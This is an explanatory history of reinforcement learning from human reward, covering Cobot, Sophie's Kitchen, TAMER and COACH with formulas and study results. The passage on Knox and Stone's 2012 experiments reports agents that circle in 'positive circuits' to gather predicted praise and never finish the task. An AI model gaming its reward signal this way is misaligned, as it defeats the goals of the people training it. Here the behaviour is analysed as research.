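# Reinforcement learning from human reward, 2001 to 2018: from Cobot to Deep TAMER

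## Human reward in standard reinforcement learning: Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, 2000 to 2006

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as one point for every line cleared in Tetris. This is called environmental reward. From about 2000, several research groups instead had a person, the trainer, watch the agent and send numbers that expressed approval or disapproval, called human reward.

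The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so with γ at 0.75 a reward ten steps away counts for about 6 per cent of its full value. Many algorithms store an estimate, Q(s,a), of the return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. To get these estimates right, the agent has to work out which earlier action a reward refers to, a problem called credit assignment.

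Thomaz (2006) points out in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that whoever defines the reward defines the task. In ordinary practice, that person is a specialist. But people who cannot program can still tell good behaviour from bad, and they can praise a useful step long before the task is complete. Animal trainers work this way. Around 2002, Kaplan and colleagues used clicker training to teach a robot dog, and Blumberg and colleagues used it to teach an animated dog in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*. In clicker training, the trainer makes a click to mark the wanted behaviour as it happens.

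Most of the early systems used the human trainer's reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as if a program had produced it. The records from two of them, Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, are detailed enough to check whether the rewards people give fit the assumptions of such an algorithm.

### Cobot

LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990, is a text-only virtual mansion. Its users move between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on one another, and everyone in the room can read what they do. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software agent that connected to LambdaMOO as an ordinary user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. From September 1999, Cobot compiled statistics on who interacted with whom and answered questions about them, but never spoke first.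 On 10 May 2000, its designers let it act unprompted. They saw no way to write rules for when a remark would be welcome, so they had users teach Cobot their preferences.

Every three or four minutes, on average, Cobot picked one of nine actions. Four of them opened a topic, either by announcing a wish to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two started a roll call, a local word game in which someone turns a remark into a slogan (being tired of Monica Lewinsky, for instance) and everyone who agrees joins in. One of these built the slogan from a noun in the recent conversation, and the other from a verb phrase. The remaining three actions were staying silent, commenting on the mood of the room, and introducing two users whom Cobot had never seen interact.

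Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at Cobot at any moment. The designers also accepted verbs that LambdaMOO users already aimed at each other and at Cobot, treating a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. The software credited any feedback that arrived before Cobot's next unprompted action to the current one, and the learning algorithm passed some of that credit back to earlier steps. This method was crude because Cobot went on answering questions in the meantime, so a hug for a good answer counted as praise for its last unprompted action.

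Cobot learned a separate linear policy for each user. Each policy added up weighted features of the situation: how active the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were in the room, which kinds of verbs people had been using, whether a roll call had just taken place, and a constant feature for the user's presence. Every feature had one weight per action, and a positive weight made that action more likely. Cobot drew its action from a mixture of the policies of the users present.

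The designers had three reasons for this arrangement. First, people differ, and an agent with a single policy would have had to learn that a user's identity matters more than, say, the rate of conversation. Second, data were scarce. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports fewer than 700 training examples a month, and a single policy would have had to represent which of some 250 users were present, creating far too many possible states for that much data to cover. Learning would have been slow, and users who saw no effect would have stopped training. Third, the designers expected a few enthusiasts to supply much of the feedback and thought it unfair for them to set Cobot's behaviour for everyone else.

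Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, and 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, drew a reward or punishment. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, called User M in the papers, gave feedback 594 times. Feedback was scarce partly by design. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) explain in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that, before the launch, the designers and a few friendly users tested the software in a private room to find out how often it could speak without annoying people. Some residents still complained about the extra noise.

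The experiment failed by the usual measure. A reinforcement learner should collect more reward per action as it improves, but Cobot collected less over time. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. First, LambdaMOO users prize novelty, and a feature that delights them at first may irritate them a few months later, so the preferences the agent is learning keep changing. Second, once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep praising it or to punish an occasional mistake.

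The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for silence. Isbell and colleagues concede that drift is hard to quantify, and they argue for it mainly from their own experience of LambdaMOO. Their evidence for silence is that net reward, in which punishments cancel praise, and the total amount of feedback, regardless of sign, both fell. If users had simply grown displeased, we would expect more punishment, which would lower net reward but keep total feedback up. The two users they examined most closely, M and S, gave less feedback over time even though Cobot's policies had come to match their preferences. But two users are not many, and boredom with training would produce the same declines. Researchers in 2017 proposed another explanation, that human reward for an action depends on how the agent has been behaving.

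Whatever its cause, fading feedback is a problem for a standard algorithm. The algorithm normally treats a step without feedback as a reward of zero, so when a satisfied trainer stops giving praise, the value estimates that earlier praise raised can fall.

Since average reward was a poor guide, Isbell and colleagues looked directly at what Cobot had learned about individual users. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M chose them with probability 0.99. A policy's entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the nine action probabilities p. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and ln 9, or about 2.2, when it chooses uniformly. User M's policy had an entropy of 0.03. An even split between the two kinds of roll call would give about 0.7, so the policy must have chosen one of them almost every time. User S had a milder preference for comments on the mood of the room. The policy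 for User S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under a uniform choice, and had an entropy of 1.93. For the great majority of users, the policy stayed close to uniform, as one would expect from 20 or fewer signals.

The policies also changed what Cobot did. When User M entered the room, Cobot's mix of actions shifted strongly towards roll calls, and it shifted back when M left. A few policies also depended on circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several, and User P, who followed Cobot to its own room and trained it there alone, appeared to want different things from it in private.

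These results show that a standard algorithm can learn a consistent preference from a person who expresses it several hundred times. The study compared the rewards a user gave with the policy fitted to those same rewards, so it did not establish that anyone enjoyed Cobot's company more as a result. The experiment also depended on the community's members, moods and in-jokes in the summer of 2000, and Isbell and colleagues say that replication is virtually impossible in a community of that kind.

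### Sophie's Kitchen

Sophie's Kitchen, a laboratory game that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built at the MIT Media Lab, allowed researchers to study the trainers more closely. In the game, a simulated robot called Sophie has to learn to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another. To bake the cake, Sophie must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray, and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the start, and every state short of the goal carries a penalty of 0.04 to discourage delay.

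Thomaz lists a successful sequence of 28 actions. The game used a discount factor of 0.75, so a reward of 1 for the finished cake would be worth 0.0004 at the first action. A trainer can therefore help a great deal by rewarding the steps along the way.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms in the field. After each action the program adjusts one estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

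Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate for any action available in that state. The sum of r and the discounted maximum is a new estimate of the return. The learning rate α, here 0.3, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Human reward was part of r. The player gave it by dragging the mouse up to draw a green bar or down to draw a red one, which sent Sophie a number between −1 and 1. A short delay after each action gave the player time to do this.

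A player could also attach a reward to an object by starting the drag on it, a feature included only to observe the players. The instructions described every such message as feedback, and the learning program did not use the choice of object.

Eighteen people took part in the first study and were paid between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie could bake at the end. All but one succeeded in teaching the task. The experimenters were interested in where the players clicked. The algorithm assumes that people use a reward to judge what the agent has just done, so a reward attached to an object should concern the last object Sophie used. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of these rewards did. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal then examined a less ambiguous case. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf contributes nothing towards a cake, so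 a player who gives it a positive reward while Sophie faces the shelf can only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 players gave such a reward.

A worked case shows what the algorithm makes of such a message. Suppose that all estimates are still zero and that Sophie, having picked up the empty bowl, puts it straight back on the shelf. The player wants the bowl on the table and sends it a reward of 1, meaning that Sophie should take it after all. The program credits the action just completed, which was putting the bowl down:

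Q = 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

Including the step cost of 0.04 would make it 0.288. Either way, the next time Sophie holds the bowl at the shelf, putting it back has a higher estimated value than carrying it anywhere. The player wanted Sophie to pick the bowl up, but the estimate for that action is still zero. If Sophie later picks it up by chance and the player sends nothing, that estimate rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, only because picking the bowl up makes it possible to put it down again. The player's sensible advice has therefore taught Sophie to keep picking the bowl up and putting it back.

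The number of players who meant their clicks as advice is a little less certain than the count of 15 suggests. In interviews, many said they had used object rewards to point Sophie to the next object, and some of these added that it "didn't seem to be working". Others said they had not understood what the object rewards were for, so some of the clicks may have been just trying out the mouse. However, well over half of the players directed a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards at the empty objects, which is hard to explain as experimentation.

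Thomaz responded by giving players a separate way to send this advice. In the revised game, players could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it. Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If a square appeared in that time, the program chose at random among the actions that involved the object; otherwise it chose among the actions with the highest estimates, as before. Players could no longer attach rewards to objects, and the update formula stayed the same. Thomaz first trained 20 agents personally on a simplified task, ten with guidance and ten without, rewarding every action in both conditions. Eleven ordinary players then used the new version, and Thomaz compared their logs with those of 17 who could only send rewards.

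| Average per trained agent | 17 players, rewards only | 11 players, rewards and guidance | Thomaz, rewards only | Thomaz, rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training trials | 28.5 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 151.5 | 92.6 |
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Failed trials before first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Distinct states visited | 124.4 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 25.9 |

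Guidance roughly halved the work for ordinary players and helped them more than it helped the expert, although the expert had an easier task, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Part of the gain can be explained without a theory of teaching, because a yellow square may reduce Sophie's possible actions from perhaps five to one or two, which means the player is partly choosing her actions. That is a respectable way to speed up learning, and the guided agents did spend more of their time in useful states (72 per cent against 60), but the experiment therefore measures the value of extra information more than the harm done by misread rewards. Separating the two would require a version in which players could send guidance that the program discarded.

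Players' rewards were also skewed towards praise, with 69.8 per cent positive on average. Sophie's improvement does not explain this, because most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still performing badly. In their 2005 article *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, which shares its title with the thesis, Thomaz and Breazeal consider two other explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needs encouragement, and some did say that they thought praise would work better. Or they may have stopped punishing because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learner does not visibly react to a negative reward until it next finds itself in the same state, which can take a long time.

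The group tried a remedy for each explanation. It gave players a way to encourage Sophie that was not tied to any particular action, and according to MacQuarrie (2012), who summarises the later journal article, praise and punishment then became more even. That favours the first explanation. To address the second, Thomaz made Sophie respond visibly to punishment. When a player sent a reward below −0.25, Sophie updated its estimate as usual and then reversed its last action if it could, putting down what it had picked up or turning back the way it had come. It could not reverse using one object on another.

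Ninety-seven people played this game on the web, some with the reversal and some without. With the reversal, failed trials per agent fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and failures before the first success fell from 6.4 to 3.9. The total number of actions fell by only 12 per cent, which could well be due to chance. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal conclude in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that a negative signal concerns both the past action and what the agent should do next. If so, a punishment is partly guidance about future actions, as a click on the empty bowl is, and a formula with a single reward term r has no term for such guidance.

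Feedback rose during training in Sophie's Kitchen, although the experimenters had expected it to tail off, as it had with Cobot in LambdaMOO. Players sent 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the ratio climbed over the first three quarters of training, in many cases to one or more per action. In interviews, players said they gave more rewards once they saw that the rewards were helping. Many also tried object rewards early but stopped when they noticed that these had no special effect. Both results can stand because the situations differed. A kitchen session ended when the player thought Sophie had learned enough, which left little time for a satisfied trainer to stop giving rewards, whereas Cobot's users trained it over five months. The kitchen players were also working for a score. In both studies, the flow of human reward depended on the trainer's view of how the learning was going,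 which is never true of an environmental reward.

The Sophie's Kitchen studies had small samples. A software fault interrupted four of the 18 sessions in the first study, so some of its analyses rest on 13 people. The players also rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on a scale of 7, which the experimenters call above average. The guidance comparison involved 28 people and one task, and its significance tests were one-tailed. The finding that most players reward what they want the agent to do next is strong enough to hold despite these limitations, but the exact size of the benefit from guidance is unreliable.

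Guidance and reversal both work around the learning rule without changing it. Sophie's program still treated each human reward as a quantity to accumulate over future steps, as it would treat points in a game. The next system, TAMER, drops this assumption and models the trainer instead.

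## Learning a model of the trainer: TAMER, 2008 to 2015

Credit assignment is hard when environmental reward comes late. In checkers, a programmed reward function may give no reward until the game ends, but a person watching can object to a bad move at once, even if it loses no pieces, because they can see where it leads. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) uses this example to argue that human reward differs in kind from environmental reward. The trainer has already assessed the action's long-term consequences, so the reward is a label on what the agent has just done. An agent that adds up future human rewards, as Sophie's program did, repeats that assessment.

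A year earlier, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin had built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a learning framework based on this idea (Knox and Stone, 2008). A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's reward and takes whichever action has the highest prediction. It is myopic, meaning that it considers only the predicted immediate reward, as if the discount factor were 0. It also ignores environmental reward, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour.

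### How TAMER learns

The framework assumes that the trainer has a function H(s,a), the reward he or she would give for action a in state s. The agent cannot observe H, so it learns an estimate, Ĥ(s,a), from the rewards it receives. Researchers now call such an estimate a reward model. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that Ĥ does not have to match the size of the rewards. If Ĥ ranks the actions available in each state in the same order as H, the agent will act exactly as it would with H itself.

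Learning Ĥ is a supervised learning problem, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples. Knox and Stone used a linear model. It describes a state and action by a list of numbers f, called features, multiplies each feature by a learned weight w, and adds up the results. At every time step the program does the following:

1. It reads h, the human reward that has arrived since the last step.
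2. If h is not zero, it computes the error, h − w·f, where f describes the previous action and w·f is the reward that the model predicted for it.
3. It changes the weights in proportion to the error: w ← w + α × error × f, where α is a small step size.
4. It observes the new state, predicts the reward for each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, an action is where a piece lands, and the features record how the placement changes the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). Suppose all the weights are zero, α is 0.1, and the agent places a piece that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one row. The trainer presses the punishment key, so h is −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1. The weight for holes becomes 0.1 × (−1)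 × 2 = −0.2, and the weight for the tallest column becomes −0.1. The agent will now predict a lower reward for any placement that makes holes, including on boards it has never seen. Sophie's program kept a separate estimate for every state and action, so a punishment changed its estimate for only one situation.

The program skips the update when h is zero, so silence from the trainer changes nothing. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent is doing well. Skipping the update solves the problem that fading praise posed for an algorithm like Cobot's, because the policy stays the same after a satisfied trainer leaves. The rule also discards some information, since a trainer who withholds praise may be expressing mild disapproval. In some later experiments, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step and treated silence as a label of zero.

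Most reinforcement learners usually have to try some actions at random, or they may never discover one better than the action they currently rate highest. With an attentive trainer, the agent can always take its highest-rated action, because each punishment lowers the prediction for an unwanted action until another overtakes it and the agent tries that one. This argument fails if there is a good action that the trainer has not thought of or cannot judge.

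Knox and colleagues also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. Someone teaching a dog to touch a mark on a wall will first reward a step towards the wall and later only a touch. A model of the trainer should therefore give more weight to recent rewards, and updating it in small, repeated steps does this. Knox and colleagues call this expectation a conjecture, and the evidence they cite is thin, because the decline in feedback to Cobot has other explanations.

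TAMER does not account for the players in Sophie's Kitchen who rewarded what they wanted to happen next. Knox and colleagues accepted that finding and compared the behavior to an owner shouting "No!" at a dog that is only staring at a cupcake. But they saw no obvious way to divide a reward between past and intended actions, so TAMER credits all of it to past actions.

### Credit in fast tasks

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, which gives the trainer time to judge each placement. In faster tasks, several actions may pass before the trainer can press a key. For these, Knox and Stone treat the trainer's delay as a random quantity with probability density f(x), where x is the number of seconds between the event and the reward. The credit for a time step is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If the step began tᵢ seconds before the reward and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds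 before it, then

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The credits add up to 1. The program uses the sum of the features of recent actions, each weighted by its action's credit, instead of the features of a single action. The density is zero below 0.2 seconds, because psychological studies of reaction times suggest that people cannot respond faster than that.

Knox and Stone tested this method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The car took an action about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed a delay spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which is a density of 2.5 per second. If a reward arrives exactly at the end of a step, that step lies between 0 and 0.15 seconds back, too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it, and gets a credit of 0. The step before it, from 0.15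 to 0.30 seconds back, overlaps the range of possible delays for 0.1 seconds and gets 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The two steps before that fall entirely within the range and get 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 each. A single key press therefore adjusts the model for three actions, although the method assumes that the trainer was responding to only one of them.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science, trained Tetris agents. Each practised on two agents, and Knox and Stone report the results for the third. They compare these with published results for programs that learned from environmental reward alone.

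| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned Tetris far faster than any other method, but its final scores were far below the best. Knox and Stone suspect the low scores came from updating the model after every action with a constant step size. Standard algorithms that update this way had also done poorly at Tetris, and when Knox and Stone tried one of them, Sarsa, it cleared only about 30 lines per game. They also suggest that a linear model may not be able to predict a trainer's rewards accurately, even if it can express a policy that clears hundreds of thousands of lines.

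The trainers may also have kept the agent's peak performance low. Most stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better, after which its policy was fixed. This also weakens the 2009 paper's claim that TAMER, unlike some other methods, does not lose skill after its peak. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the evidence for the claim comes from a session in which one of them trained the agent, since most participants had stopped too early to test it.

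For Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, an episode being one attempt to reach the top of the hill. Knox and Stone counted the first agent as practice. They compared the TAMER agents with two versions of Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, which learned from an environmental reward of −1 per step. They tuned one version to collect as much reward as possible over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and were about level with it afterwards, so their total reward over the whole run was higher. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while agents with the five worst fell somewhat behind the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as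 the other fifteen.

This is a stricter test than Tetris, because the competing algorithms used the same kind of linear model and Knox and Stone had tuned them for the task. TAMER's advantage was also smaller. In both tasks, a person's judgement replaced much of the early trial and error, but it did not take the agent beyond what a good autonomous learner could eventually reach.

### Adding environmental reward

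When a task also has a programmed reward, an agent could learn quickly from the trainer and then improve on its own. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) describe human reward as rich in information "yet flawed" and environmental reward as "poor yet flawless". They took two reward models from the Mountain Car study, one from a middling trainer and one from the best of the 19. They then tested eight ways of using these models to help a Sarsa agent over 500 episodes.

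Some of the methods changed what the agent learned from, for instance by adding Ĥ to the environmental reward or by starting the agent's value estimates at a multiple of Ĥ. Others changed only how it chose its actions. The most effective was of this latter kind:

a = argmax [Q(s,a) + weight × Ĥ(s,a)]

For each action, the agent adds its own estimate, Q, to the weighted prediction of human reward, then takes the action with the highest total. The weight shrinks by 2 per cent after each episode, so about 13 per cent of it remains after 100 episodes. The trainer's opinion influences the agent early on, but Q is learned from environmental reward alone, so the trainer's mistakes do not enter it. With both reward models, this method collected more reward over the 500 episodes than Sarsa alone. Almost all the combinations that were ahead of Sarsa after 500 episodes stayed ahead when Knox and Stone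 gave Sarsa 1,000 episodes.

The gains depended on the agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action would lead to. Sarsa alone did best when these started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. Trying an action could then only lower its estimate, so the actions the trainer recommended soon looked worse than those the agent had never tried. The combinations worked better when the estimates started at about −120, roughly the total reward a good policy gets from a difficult starting point.

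One of the weaker methods used the reward model only to judge which states were desirable, and it had little effect. Knox and Stone infer that human reward mostly indicates which action is better in a given state, and much less which states are worth reaching. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use the second kind of information. The study covers one task and two trainers, so the ranking of the eight methods may not hold elsewhere.

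### Why a long horizon fails

TAMER's discount factor was 0, Cobot's was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75, while programmers who write their own reward functions rarely use one below 0.9. In 2012, Knox and Stone noted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that every earlier system trained by human reward had discounted future reward unusually steeply, and they proposed a reason.

Trainers give more praise than punishment. Players in Sophie's Kitchen had done so, and of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, while the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave mostly praise. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, an agent that can walk in a circle and receive more praise than punishment on each lap can keep accumulating reward forever, whereas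 reaching the goal ends the reward. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

Suppose an agent is one step from the goal, on a loop where each step earns an average of 0.5, and the final step to the goal would earn 1. Staying on the loop is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + …, or 0.5/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 that is 50, so the agent never finishes. With γ at 0.7 it is 1.67, still more than the 1 for finishing. Finishing is worth more only when γ is below 0.5. A fully myopic agent (γ = 0) compares 1 with 0.5 and finishes. A trainer could prevent the problem at higher values of γ by making sure that no loop has a positive total reward, but that is an unnatural way to praise.

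The 2012 paper tests this explanation in two ways. In the first experiment, Knox and Stone took the reward models of all 19 Mountain Car trainers and had a Sarsa agent learn from each one, using discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Training lasted 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each. With γ at 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. Yet under every model, the predicted human reward per episode was higher with γ at 1 than at 0, so the agents failed at the task while succeeding at earning predicted reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were moving in loops.

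Those trainers had taught a myopic agent, however, and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone recruited people online to train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The agent learned a reward model as in TAMER, and used a map of the maze to plan ahead with one of five discount factors. Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Among the 42 trainers whose data they kept, success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), as was that between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance. Of the 42 reward models, 35 had at least one positive circuit.

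The trainers did adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most of them punished more than they praised, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. A designer could force the same result by making all rewards negative, which would always give the agent an incentive to end the episode. But the agent would then have as much incentive to end it by driving off a cliff as by reaching the goal.

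A better remedy is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) repeated the maze experiment with one change: the agent treated reaching the water as an ordinary move back to the start, so it could expect more praise afterwards. With 107 trainers, success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, and it was highest at 0.99, though not significantly so. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time a far-sighted agent had learned successfully from a live trainer.

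Far-sighted agents also coped better with change. A myopic agent learns only which step to take, so the trainer has to teach every step. Knox and Stone blocked the route two cells from the water for the agents that had learned it. Nine of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 found a way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. When they placed the robot in cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 reached the water from every one. The blocked path is better evidence that some trainers had conveyed the goal itself, because an agent placed off the route can use its map to head for the nearest stretch that earned praise without having learned that the water is the goal.

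This success depended on the maze being very small. The agent could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times between moves, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone switched to a method that plans outwards from the agent's current position, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise is again the cause, because it gives cells near the agent positive estimates while unexplored cells stay at zero, so the agent keeps returning to places it knows. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Knox and Stone therefore recommend myopic learning for practical applications and leave the longer horizon to research.

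Knox and Stone's case for myopia changed between 2008 and 2015. In 2008 they argued that the trainer has already taken the future into account when giving reward. By 2015 they relied mainly on the excess of praise and the limits of planning. The maze results suggest that some human reward contains information about goals that a myopic agent cannot use.

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treated each "right" or "wrong" from the trainer as evidence about whether the action was the best one, rather than as an amount of reward. If the trainer's signals are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" signals, the probability that it is a best action is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). When C is 0.8, two more "right" than "wrong" signals give a probability of 94 per cent. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, this approach beat Knox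 and Stone's best method in most conditions, but the teacher was a simulation whose error rate the program knew in advance.

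## COACH and Deep TAMER, 2017 to 2018

TAMER assumes that a trainer gives the same reward for a given action in a given state whether the agent is a beginner or nearly perfect. In 2017 two research groups tried to improve on TAMER. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, rejected this assumption and designed a new algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, kept the assumption and replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network so that the agent could learn from images.

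### The virtual-dog study

Fading rewards, like those Cobot received, are weak evidence that trainers change their opinion of an action, because tired or bored trainers would also reward less. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for an effect that fatigue could not explain. They tested whether some people would praise an action and others would punish it, depending on what the agent had done before.

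The experimenters recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every move, the participant gave feedback with a slider, whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The experimenters recorded the slider's position as a number from −50 to 50.

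The dog was in fact following a script. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant learned in advance which kind of dog they had, saw examples of all three behaviours, and then watched their dog for two episodes. In the third episode every dog behaved like an "alright" one, so its first move was the same for everyone. The participants rated that move very differently:

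| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean reward for the first move of the third | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The people who had watched a bad dog gave significantly higher rewards than either of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both comparisons), which did not differ significantly from each other. Half of the first group gave 24 or more, but some members must have punished the dog, because the group's mean would otherwise have been at least 12.

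MacGlashan and colleagues call human reward of this kind policy-dependent feedback. The study is good evidence that it exists, at least in a short task where people know the dog's history. It does not show exactly how reward depends on past behaviour, and COACH requires a specific form of that dependence.

### The advantage as a model of human reward

The answer that MacGlashan and colleagues chose is the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

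A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the average return if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do in that state.

In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with a state that has three actions. Suppose these lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the worst action, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of +1. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, V is about 3 and the middle action has an advantage of −1. A trainer who rewards by advantage will therefore praise the middle action at first and punish it later. The trainer will also praise the best action less as the agent adopts it, because its advantage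 falls from 2 towards 0. Behaviour analysts teach professional trainers to do both.

The dog study supports only part of this model. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of 0, so people who had already watched an "alright" dog twice should have left the slider near the middle. Instead, they clearly punished the dog (p < 0.01). People who had watched a good dog should have punished the detour more than this group did, but they punished it slightly less. Participants may have compared the dog partly with its own past behavior and partly with their instructions, in which case neither the advantage nor TAMER's fixed function fully describes their feedback.

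### How COACH learns

COACH belongs to a family of algorithms called actor-critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected, and on average this estimate equals the advantage. If the trainer's reward already approximates the advantage, the agent does not need a critic, and COACH simply puts the human reward f in its place:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

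Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α is the learning rate, π(s,a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The agent takes more probable actions more often and so collects more rewards for them, and dividing by π(s,a) corrects for this.

Suppose a COACH agent has two equally likely actions, each with a single parameter that sets its probability, and the learning rate α is 0.05. A reward of 1 raises the probability of the action just taken from 50 to 51.2 per cent, and a reward of −1 lowers it to 48.8 per cent. If the trainer gives no reward, the probabilities stay the same. TAMER also ignores silence, but it compares each reward with a prediction, whereas COACH strengthens an action after any positive reward, however small.

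MacGlashan and colleagues show that this update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The result assumes that the trainer's reward equals, on average, either Q(s,a) or Q(s,a) minus an amount that does not depend on the action. The advantage is one such reward. A trainer could meet this condition exactly only by seeing the agent's policy directly, so the guarantee applies to an ideal trainer. Real trainers have to estimate the policy by watching the agent, and the dog study suggests that even then they do not reward by advantage alone.

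For live training, COACH also has to decide which past action a reward refers to. TAMER spreads the credit over a range of possible delays. COACH assumes one fixed delay and then uses an eligibility trace, a running total of recent updates in which older ones count for less:

e ← λ × e + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a), then θ ← θ + α × f × e

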